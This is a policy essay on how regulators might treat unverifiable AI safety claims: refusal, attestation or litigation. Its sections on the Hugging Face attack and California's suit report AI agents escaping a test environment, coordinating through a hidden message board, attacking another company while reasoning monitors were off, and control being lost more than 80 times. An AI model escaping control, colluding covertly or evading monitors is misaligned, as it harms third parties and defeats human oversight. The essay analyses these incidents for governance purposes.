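The FDA's task is easier than an AI regulator's in several ways. Doctors mostly agree on what counts as recovery or death, so a trial can have a clear result. A tablet sold years after its trial has the same chemistry as the one tested, whereas new scaffolding can give an old model new abilities. Patients also don't try to make the tablet dangerous to other people, as some users do with AI models.

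The FDA, however, cannot prove that a drug has no rare side effects, because the 3/*n* rule applies to them as well. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be about one in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 cases among a million users. The agency approves such drugs anyway and watches for reports of harm. This can work for drugs because a rare side effect injures one patient at a time, and doctors may notice the pattern after a few cases. But a model that gave effective help with a weapon just once might contribute to thousands of deaths before anyone noticed the problem.

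The FDA also has a rule for cases where the proper test would be unethical, such as infecting people with anthrax to see whether a drug works. Since 2002 the agency has accepted animal studies in such cases if scientists understand the disease and the drug well enough to expect the same effect in people. It approved the anthrax treatment raxibacumab on this basis in 2012. AI testers use proxy tasks for a similar reason, but nobody has yet established that failing the proxy task predicts failing the real one. Research on that link would do more to make refusal workable than a stricter demand for proof.

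### The 2026 order and the Fable 5 directive

The executive order on AI that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 says that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later, the government took an AI model off the market. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that the order made participation voluntary and shortened the 90-day review proposed in an earlier draft. Agencies were to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency would use to decide which models the scheme covers. The developer of a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before wider release. The next step is a release to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government select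 together.

On 12 June the government issued an export control directive against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. According to Sexton, another company had found a way round the model's safeguards and told officials who had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says the directive barred foreign nationals from using the model, even if they lived in the United States. Anthropic found the ban so hard to enforce that it shut the model down for everyone. The government relied on verbal evidence and produced no report from an expert evaluation. The government lifted the restrictions some weeks later, after private talks, and Fable returned with tighter safeguards.

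The officials may have had good reason to act, since a working way around the safeguards disproves a claim that there is none. The quick reversal also gives some support to the premise that a regulator can undo a mistaken refusal, although customers around the world lost access in the meantime. But the government had published no standard for how safe the model had to be, so Anthropic had to find out through negotiation, and its competitors learned nothing they could apply to their own models. Developers can't respond to a refusal with the right evidence if they don't know what evidence would count.

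### For and against mandatory vetting

Sexton concludes that the United States should review every frontier model before release and block any that fails. Sexton says the White House already has a veto, but an unpredictable one that depends on a developer's relations with the administration. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities to Fable 5 but received very different treatment. Sexton would assign the reviews either to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, or to government-licensed private verifiers, and wants to raise CAISI's budget from $15 million to at least $100 million.

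Sexton cites the vetting of medicines, nuclear technology and cars as precedents. Cars are a poor example, because the US system for them is closer to CE marking than to FDA approval. Manufacturers certify for themselves that new models meet federal safety standards, and the regulator tests some of them afterwards.

The Cato Institute expects any vetting agency to become politicised and to fall under the influence of the companies it regulates. It is just as critical of the current informal arrangement, which it calls "a licensing system in disguise". In its view, a formal process like the FDA's is deeply flawed but at least ties decisions to specific risks and gives companies some predictability and due process. The informal arrangement does none of this, and Cato wants Congress to replace it with clear criteria and limits on the regulator's power.

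The two sides therefore agree that an unwritten power to refuse is the worst option. They disagree mainly about whether a written one would stay fair. Cato's worry about retaliation is plausible after June, but it also supports published reasons and appeals, which Cato itself recommends. Neither side explains what a reviewer should do when the tests are inconclusive, as they usually will be for an absence claim near the threshold. Sexton describes a finding of safety as "an assessment, not a scientific fact", which suggests that a reviewer could approve a model on the balance of the evidence. Every developer would then have to submit to a review but would not have to prove its claim.

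### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Its strictest duties would apply to developers that, over three years, have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. These developers would each have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body that the Commerce Department licenses.

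The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets these verifiers see unredacted records and question staff, and requires them to report to the department at least every six months. A responsible official signs each report, certifying that it is accurate and omits nothing material. The report must also describe any important limit on the verifier's access, much like the "Not checked" row in the sample annotation. If officials think the developer has redacted too much of the public version, the department can read the original and decide. Such a review would have helped readers of METR's assessment.

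The developer pays its verifier, so the verifier might be lenient. The bill counters this by requiring the department to revoke a verifier's licence if models it verified turn out to lack adequate protection. The verifier can keep its licence if it identified the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. TÜV Rheinland worked under much weaker rules when it assessed the maker of the breast implants.

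Verifiers assess whether the developer's precautions are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. They do not have to establish that the model lacks a dangerous capability, which would be impossible to prove. But a private company then has to weigh, say, faster medical research against a small chance of a pandemic. Elected politicians would be better placed to make that tradeoff.

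A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* explains what can follow:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and may suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first.
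2. With a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary may issue a final order lasting up to 90 days, and may renew it only on a fresh finding.
3. The developer can ask for an expedited hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court.
4. A developer that disobeys faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful disobedience is a crime.

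Under this bill, the government bears the burden of proof. If nobody can confirm or refute the developer's claim, the Secretary has no basis for finding an imminent risk, and the model goes on sale. Sexton similarly complains that the bill never requires anyone to decide before release whether to block a model. The emergency power is still valuable when evidence of danger turns up. Unlike a refusal of release, it also covers models that a developer uses only internally.

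### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill in Congress that would make blocking a model harder still. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and involved either more than $1 billion in damage or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to issue the order, and no other agency could suspend a model.

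Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or independent evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale. Evaluators would register with the department but could certify their own competence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits.

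An Anthropic spokesperson called the draft's contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws, which it admitted was "not precise enough". Hashim is very critical of the draft, but considers its provisions on companies' security and automated AI research better than those in the FRONTIER Act. There is a reasonable case for involving a judge, especially after officials issued the Fable 5 directive without publishing their evidence. But a judge who owes the department's experts no deference, and who must find an imminent danger, would almost always have to let an unverifiable claim pass.

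### Where the bills stand

By early December the proposals in Congress had moved towards refusal. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous, though most of it would take effect only after 18 months. The third is Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte has not formally joined. The July version of that act would have overridden stronger state laws, but none of these three bills would.

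| Measure | Before release | If nobody can settle the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order of 2 June | Developer may offer up to 30 days' access | Developer may release, but officials may use other powers |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Verifier assesses the largest developers' precautions continuously; no approval needed | Developer may release |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators check models; no approval needed | Developer may release unless a court finds imminent risk |
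| MONITOR Act | Developer needs approval | No release until the regulator approves |

Congress has passed none of these bills. Any still pending when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Meanwhile, the administration has gone beyond the voluntary order. Hashim and colleagues write that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, and that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

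### Refusing part of what the developer wants

A regulator can also allow a restricted release. The FDA eventually approved thalidomide in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy. Only registered doctors could prescribe it, only registered pharmacies could supply it, and women who might become pregnant had to take regular pregnancy tests. The drug was as dangerous to a fetus as it had been in 1960, but doctors now knew the danger and whom to protect from it.

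The regulator in the opening example could similarly let the developer sell access through its own servers but refuse to let it publish the weights. This would be the easiest refusal to defend, because the developer could still withdraw the model if a later test went badly. The regulator could also limit the model to vetted laboratories at first. Sexton recommends giving defenders of critical infrastructure early access, so that they can fix weaknesses before attackers can use the same model to find them. Anthropic already does something similar voluntarily, offering Mythos only to organisations that apply.

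A limited release reduces the number of possible attackers and preserves some of the benefits, but it is less useful as a test. If a thousand vetted biologists use a model for vaccine research and report no problems, they have shown that it is useful for that work, but they were not trying to build a weapon. If the regulator wants evidence about the absence claim, it should make the developer pay some of those biologists to attack the model and report every result. Someone also has to choose who gets early access, and without published criteria they could show the favouritism that Sexton and Cato both fear.

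A regulator can also set conditions in place of a proof that nobody can supply. It might allow general release only if the developer keeps its biological filters on, stores the weights securely and reports serious misuse within a day. An inspector could check most of these conditions with existing methods. Article 52 of the EU's AI Act works roughly this way, since a provider whose arguments fail gets extra duties instead of a ban.

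Finally, the regulator can set an expiry date on either the refusal or the permission. Sexton wants decisions to block or release a model to be "time-bound and reversible". Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, an order blocking a model expires after 90 days, and the model returns to the market unless the Secretary makes a new finding. If the permission expires instead, as in the sample annotation, the developer has to come back with better evidence or stop selling. An expiring permission is therefore more cautious than the FRONTIER Act's rule, which favours the developer when a claim is still unsettled on the expiry date. A regulator that chooses an expiring permission should decide in advance which evidence would earn a renewal and confirm that someone can produce it by then, because otherwise it has only postponed the ban.

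## Leaving false claims to later litigation

A regulator that neither refuses a claim nor asks anyone to swear to it leaves the claim to the courts. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell argued that whether this works better than setting rules in advance depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

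### Shavell's four factors

Liability has an advantage when a company knows more about its product than the regulator does. A company that expects to pay for accidents will use its knowledge to prevent them, without the regulator having to learn it first. The developer in the opening example can judge better than the regulator whether its model can help with a biological weapon, though it may not know either. It does know how thoroughly its staff have checked, and the prospect of a lawsuit may make them check more thoroughly.

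However, a company can't lose more than it owns. If a developer has $10 billion and its model might do $100 billion of damage, the threat of a lawsuit gives it no more reason to be careful than if the damage were $10 billion. The asbestos maker Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982, facing thousands of lawsuits, and since 1995 the trust that took over its asbestos debts has paid claimants at most a tenth of the value of their claims. A pandemic could cost far more. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers put the cost of Covid-19 to the United States alone at about $16 trillion. OpenAI's valuation, which the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) gives as over $850 billion, is about 5% of that, and it would almost certainly fall if the company's model had helped to start a pandemic.

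Victims also don't always sue. Shavell noted that they may not when harm is spread thinly over many people, appears only years later, or can't be traced to its source. People injured by a biological weapon would have good reason to sue a developer, but they might never learn which model the attacker used, or whether the attacker used one.

Courts cost less to run than a regulator that checks claims, because they spend money only on disputes, while the regulator must check every model, including the harmless ones. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a limited audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, so checking 50 releases a year would cost $15 million to $30 million even if every claim were true. This is a good reason to leave ordinary claims to the courts, but the saving is tiny compared with the damage from one serious cyberattack.

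Shavell concluded that rules and liability usually work best together. In a second paper that year, he showed that a regulator can set a lower standard if companies also face liability. For AI, the right mixture of rules and liability depends on the claim. The maker of a CV-screening tool can probably pay for most of the harm from a false claim, and rejected applicants have some chance of finding out whose software rejected them. If a model helps to kill thousands of people, its developer probably can't pay for the harm, and the victims may not be able to identify the developer.

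### Causation and delay

A plaintiff must normally prove that the injury would not have happened without the model. An attacker who consulted a model may also have read scientific papers, asked a friend and tried two rival models. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, the chat logs may show the answers the attacker received, but if the attacker downloaded the weights, there may be no logs.

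*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) points out that courts already struggle to tell whether a doctor or an AI system caused a patient's injury, even when the doctor reviewed the system's advice and made the final decision. Kierans and colleagues expect this to be far harder with systems that act on their own in many fields.

Another difficulty is that courts often hold the attacker alone responsible unless the crime was foreseeable. An unchecked absence claim could therefore help the developer that made it, because the developer could say that it had no reason to expect the misuse. It could hardly say this if it had warned the public about weapons. The plaintiff would then have to show that the denial was careless, which requires the developer's test records. Kierans and colleagues prefer the rule for nuclear power, under which an operator with inadequate security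 remains liable for harm that outsiders cause.

Litigation can also take many years. Local governments in California sued the makers of lead paint in 2000, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. During a case that long, an AI developer could rely on similar claims to release dozens of newer models.

### Ways to strengthen liability

No court can collect full damages after a catastrophe, so in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts charge developers for the risk earlier, when a model causes a smaller accident that could have been much worse. The developer would pay punitive damages for that risk as well as compensation for the actual harm.

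Suppose that one in every 1,000 accidents of a certain kind would cause $1 trillion of damage, more than any company could pay. The court would add a thousandth of that sum, $1 billion, to the damages for each smaller accident. A developer would then have to take the risk of a catastrophe into account, even though nobody could make it pay for one.

US courts usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, a condition Weil wants to drop. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If the accident did $20 million of damage, the extra $1 billion would be 50 times the compensation. Someone would also have to justify the one-in-1,000 figure, and experts may disagree about it as much as they do about the original claim.

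Weil would also treat the training and deployment of the most advanced models as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite. The developer would then pay for the harm it caused even if it had been careful. This suits unverifiable claims because the court would not have to decide whether the developer reasonably believed its own tests. The plaintiff would still have to prove that the model caused the injury.

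A legislature could make developers buy insurance, which Weil also supports. An insurer can pay damages that the developer can't, and has a reason to inspect the developer's safeguards before any harm occurs. But the insurer would face the same scientific obstacles as the regulator. If it could not estimate the risk, it might refuse cover, and then a private company, instead of the regulator, would be stopping the developer from going ahead.

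US nuclear power shows another limit of insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 makes the industry carry insurance and pool its resources, but caps its liability at the total, now about $16 billion. Kierans and colleagues note that the cap helps victims get paid quickly but does not limit the harm itself. They still suggest offering AI developers a similar cap in return for certification of their safety practices. That might persuade companies to take part, but it would weaken Weil's incentive, since a developer would have no financial reason to prevent damage above the cap.

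Their proposal on records has fewer drawbacks. They want developers to document their safety decisions throughout training as well as at release, and to record unexpected abilities, trade-offs and a plan for halting development. They argue that US courts could already hold a developer to such practices even if few companies follow them. In a 1932 case, a court found a tugboat's owner at fault for not carrying a working radio receiver, although most tugboats had none. The court reasoned that a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, a court could find a developer negligent for not keeping test logs, which cost almost nothing to store.

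Records help injured people only if they can see them. A proposed EU directive on AI liability would have let courts order the maker of a high-risk system to hand over evidence, and presume a breach of duty if the maker refused. The Commission abandoned the proposal in 2025. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, partly fills the gap. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order disclosure, and if the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It is less clear whether a court would find a model defective because its answers helped a criminal.

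### The attack on Hugging Face

The main current test case for later litigation began with an accident during safety testing. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. (Avijit Ghosh, who co-wrote *Catastrophic Liability*, worked there.) OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their hacking ability, according to Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026). Regulators need tests without safeguards to judge an absence claim, but such tests can be dangerous.

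Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's change from nonprofit control to a more commercial structure, assembled a timeline that draws largely on the company's own disclosures:

- **12 May:** Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart begin exchanging messages on an improvised board. Staff notice the board that month but don't understand its significance.
- **27 June:** OpenAI's responders link suspicious activity to the evaluation but advise that they need not stop it.
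- **4 July:** The agents crash an internal server. OpenAI rebuilds the service, which wipes the message board.
- **7 July:** OpenAI resumes its hacking evaluations.
- **Later in July:** About 700 agents attack Hugging Face over a weekend. They run code on its servers, steal credentials and copy private code.
- **21 July:** OpenAI announces that its models were responsible.

OpenAI took about a week to realise this, and only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. It has acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' written reasoning were not running on these evaluations. It also says the agents obtained only a limited amount of Hugging Face's private data and none belonging to its own customers.

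In a letter of 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and other state attorneys general accused OpenAI of failing to confirm that its test environment was actually isolated. California opened a formal investigation that month and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

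### California v. OpenAI

On 16 November, California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* contains allegations that no court has yet tested. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it ran its experiments "under strict control and with constant oversight", a phrase that is the state's summary of several statements rather than a quotation. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and that it broke its own internal policies. According to the state, OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

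That number needs careful reading because, as Radar Digital points out, a loss of control isn't necessarily a successful attack on someone else. The state says only 27 of the incidents were public when it sued.

California relies on two old bodies of law, unfair competition and public nuisance. Its Unfair Competition Law forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or likely to deceive the public. The state can prove a breach without showing that anyone knew a statement was false, which it would have to show for perjury. A public nuisance claim requires a substantial and unreasonable interference with the rights of a large number of people, and California argues that unsafe testing endangers anyone with a connected computer.

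A court can order a company to stop a nuisance, so the state doesn't have to wait for a worse accident. But a judge who orders OpenAI to change its practices will have to decide which safeguards are good enough, and will have no better test for that than a regulator has. Some advocates want the courts to go much further. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reported that a coalition of online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies on 12 November to halt further development. If the coalition won, the court would in effect be imposing a refusal.

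California has not brought a separate claim under its own AI act of 2025, Senate Bill 53, even though the act forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The Unfair Competition Law also covers business practices that break another statute, so a breach of the 2025 act could still support that claim. There are several likely reasons for building the case on older law:

- The attack on Hugging Face came nowhere near the act's threshold for a catastrophic risk, so OpenAI could argue that its assurances about testing were not about such risks.
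- California alleges that OpenAI failed to carry out the monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). But in May 2026 OpenAI published a separate, narrower framework to comply with the act, and Not For Private Gain says it mostly covers models that the company releases to outsiders. The escaped agents were running on internal ones.
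- The act provides for fines, whereas the older laws let the state ask for changes to OpenAI's conduct and for the profits it made from the alleged practices.

Fines under the older law could also add up to large sums. California seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so 400 violations would equal the 2025 act's maximum of $1 million for a single violation. In 2022, a state appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The total was that high because the company had sent out so many misleading communications.

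OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit singles out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack, and would keep working with the attorney general (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Not For Private Gain gives some support to the comparison, saying that Anthropic's and Meta's models also got into other organisations' systems after staff accidentally left them unconfined, though it considers OpenAI's incident the most serious. A shared problem may make the accident easier to excuse, but it does not answer the allegation that OpenAI misdescribed its own precautions.

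### Thin answers to the subpoenas

California had the power to demand documents, but it sued OpenAI without a full list of the incidents. The California Attorney General says that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications", and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. The state accuses the company of repeatedly obstructing its investigation (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI describes its conduct as extensive and transparent.

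The argument for deferral is that the truth should be clearer after an accident, and the attack did prove that the agents could get out. But California still depends on OpenAI's records to learn what the company knew and when, as it would have before the tests began. Now that the case has started, a judge can order the company to produce documents and punish it for refusing, which a regulator without those powers could not do. Even so, arguments over what the company must hand over can take months or years.

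The assurances in dispute are also easier to check than an absence claim. They concern the company's conduct, and its logs can show whether monitors were running on a particular evaluation. If California has trouble establishing that, it would have far more trouble proving that a developer should have known its model could help with a weapon.

Suppose OpenAI had been required to file a sworn statement every three months in which it affirmed that its monitors had run on every hacking evaluation and listed every time an agent had left its test environment. Suppose it also had to keep the supporting evidence.

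| Question for the court | What California has described so far | What a sworn statement and evidence file could add |
|---|---|---|
| What did OpenAI promise? | Public statements and policies whose meaning the two sides can dispute | Exact wording, a date and a named signer |
| Were the monitors running? | OpenAI's acknowledgement, after the attack, that some were not | Logs for each evaluation |
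| How often did agents escape control? | A total of more than 80, without full details | A dated entry for each known incident |
| Who saw the warnings? | Scattered evidence from OpenAI's later reports | Internal incident reports and the decisions that followed |

The sworn statement might have done more good before the attack than in court. An officer who had to swear that monitors were running would have had a strong reason to ask whether they were, and could have learned in June that they weren't. The duty to keep evidence would have required a copy of the message board before anyone rebuilt the service.

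An oath attached only to releases would not have covered any of this, because OpenAI had not released the models. An officer also could not have listed escapes that nobody at the company had noticed. Under the 2025 act's duty to report critical safety incidents, a loss of control normally counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The act may therefore not have required anyone to report most of the 80 incidents to the state.

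After the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the act, which it had lobbied against the year before. An expert quoted in Fortune (2026) thought the request might also help OpenAI by hindering its competitors.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the Florida suit

An earlier dispute is much closer to the opening example because it concerns an actual absence claim. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking its own framework, and therefore California's act, by releasing the model without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that this rating required. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the argument that followed.

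OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. The company relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgment, and conceded that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove the ability was absent, since an earlier, weaker model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

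The two sides also disagreed about what the framework meant. OpenAI called its wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the report it published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode did not find the wording ambiguous. A company that writes its own rule can interpret it favourably when the rule becomes inconvenient. A court would then have to settle the rule's meaning before considering the evidence about the model.

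The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and the accusation has had no known outcome. In September, Not For Private Gain still described the breach only as something "some have claimed". The complaint shows how leaving a claim to later litigation can fail without anyone choosing that result. Nobody had suffered an obvious injury, the possible fine was small, and neither side could prove its case about the model's autonomy.

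OpenAI published its narrower framework three months later. It says the company "may" seek outside input, whereas the older Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to working with third parties. The new framework also omits the promise to stop development at the most dangerous capability levels. OpenAI may have had other reasons for these changes, but one would expect them from a company whose promises had become legally binding. The older framework remains in force as company policy.

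Florida sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users on 1 June 2026, before California filed its suit. Florida alleges that OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as safe and reliable while encouraging vulnerable people to kill themselves, assisting mass shooters and exposing children to an addictive product. Like California, it relies on public nuisance and a law against deceptive business practices. The state has also opened a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's conversations with the gunman who killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

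By November at least eight states were suing over harm from ChatGPT. OpenAI responded that it built protections for children into the product and will keep improving it. These cases have identifiable victims and chat logs, so they are better suited to litigation than a dispute over a hidden capability. But some of the disputed statements are vague. Florida quotes OpenAI as calling safety "core to our mission", which a court might well treat as an aspiration that nobody can prove false.

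Florida also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Altman signed no certificate about ChatGPT's safety, so the state has to connect him to the product in other ways. The Florida Attorney General alleges that he personally chose which features went into production and approved the deceptive conduct. A signed attestation would have made it much easier to show what he had vouched for, though the state would still need to prove that the attestation was false.

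### How false claims come to light

Many false claims come to light only because something has gone wrong, and sometimes the victim notices before the developer does. Hugging Face detected the attack on its servers before OpenAI knew about it. OpenAI's models had also reached the websites of four Australian agencies in June, but the company did not name the agencies until late September (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*). Australia learned from an email to a public inbox that a model had got into a non-public Medicare portal (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry*). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the Australian parliament in October that the company should have handled its response better.

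A break-in leaves traces on someone's computer, but a false claim about biological weapons might produce no warning before an attack. A false claim that nobody tests in practice could go undetected for years. In such cases, courts depend on people who can see the evidence earlier.

Outside evaluators can find a problem before anyone is hurt, but the company usually decides what they may see and publish. METR could read the private version of Anthropic's report, and so discovered that the public version understated how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. On the day California sued OpenAI, the company announced that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing (Mills, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*).

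Employees often know more than any evaluator, and they have more to lose. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had done it. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

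Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. A company has to be able to punish careless handling of secrets, especially when those secrets could help an attacker, and a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while doing something useful for the public. Even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, other employees may now be more cautious about what they tell an evaluator.

California's whistleblower protections might not reassure employees, because the protections cover reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company and do not mention outside evaluators. A legislature that wants to rely on later litigation could add approved evaluators to that list and require companies to tell staff exactly what they may share with these evaluators. An employee who doubted an absence claim could then tell someone able to run another test, without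 first deciding whether the company had broken the law.

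## Comparing the three responses in a worked example

A regulator that refuses a safety claim loses the model's benefits if the model is harmless, while one that lets the claim pass, sworn or unsworn, accepts some harm if the model is dangerous. A simple calculation can compare these losses. Its numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them, but it shows which facts the choice depends on.

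### The calculation

Consider an absence claim that the regulator cannot check before it must decide.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that the claim is false | 0.05 |
| *B* | Benefit of release if the claim is true | 100 |
| *H* | Harm from release if the claim is false and nothing reduces it | Varies |
| *d* | Share of the harm that the threat of lawsuits prevents | 0.2 |
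| *s* | Share of developers with false claims who will not sign | 0.4 |
| *t* | Share of developers with true claims who will not sign | 0.1 |
| *c* | Share of the harm avoided because the public annotation brings earlier correction | 0.2 |

If the regulator refuses, the model does no good and no harm, so refusal is worth 0. Under litigation the model always goes on sale, which is worth

(1 − *p*)*B* − *p*(1 − *d*)*H* = 95 − 0.04*H*.

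Under attestation with annotation, only developers who sign may release, so the regulator keeps out some harmless models along with some dangerous ones. This is worth

(1 − *p*)(1 − *t*)*B* − *p*(1 − *s*)(1 − *c*)*H* = 85.5 − 0.024*H*.

Litigation and attestation have equal value when 0.016*H* = 9.5, or *H* is about 594. The value of attestation falls to zero when *H* is 85.5/0.024, or about 3,560. Litigation is therefore best if the harm from a false claim is less than about six times the benefit of a true one. Attestation is best from about six to 36 times, and refusal is best above that.

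| *H* | Litigation | Attestation | Refusal | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 83 | 78.3 | 0 | Litigation |
| 1,000 | 55 | 61.5 | 0 | Attestation |
| 3,000 | −25 | 13.5 | 0 | Attestation |
| 5,000 | −105 | −34.5 | 0 | Refusal |

The oath causes a loss of 9.5 however large the harm is, because one in ten developers with harmless models will not sign. It also keeps out 40% of false claims. That figure is optimistic because it is close to the best result in the tax game described earlier, where the players knew exactly what they had earned. The value of *c* may be optimistic too, given how many people misread the disclaimer on supplements.

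### When the signer does not know

If every developer with a false claim sincerely believes it, all of them sign and *s* is 0. Attestation is then worth 85.5 − 0.04*H*, which is 9.5 less than litigation at every level of harm, because it keeps out some harmless models and no dangerous ones.

Setting *s* to 0 slightly understates the value of the oath. Developers who cannot tell whether their claims are true would probably refuse to sign at the same rate whether the claims were true or false. If 10% refuse in both groups, attestation is worth nine-tenths as much as litigation, as if the regulator had banned one model in ten at random. Attestation is still never the best choice, because litigation is better when the value of litigation is positive, and refusal is better than both when that value is negative.

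An oath can reveal only what the signer knows, and the economics of disclosure depends on the same condition. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considered a seller whose statements anyone can check after the sale. If a box can hold up to 100 apples and the seller promises "at least six", sensible buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. The seller gains nothing by hiding the number, and so "discloses the truth when he knows it". A developer who has not found out whether its model can help with a weapon has no such truth to disclose, however sceptical the regulator is.

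More generally, attestation is the best choice at some level of harm only if

(1 − *s*)(1 − *c*) < (1 − *t*)(1 − *d*).

When the flag and the threat of lawsuits are equally effective, the condition reduces to *s* > *t*, meaning the oath must turn away a larger share of false claimants than of true ones. The condition doesn't depend on *p* or *B*, so a regulator can assess whether an oath is worth considering without knowing how often developers are wrong.

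### Adding liability, or lifting a refusal later

Injured people can usually still sue after an officer has signed, although the calculation so far has treated attestation and litigation as alternatives. If the flag prevents 20% of the harm and the threat of lawsuits prevents 20% of the rest, 64% of the harm remains. Attestation is then worth 85.5 − 0.0192*H* and is the best choice when *H* is between about 457 and 4,450, a wider range than before.

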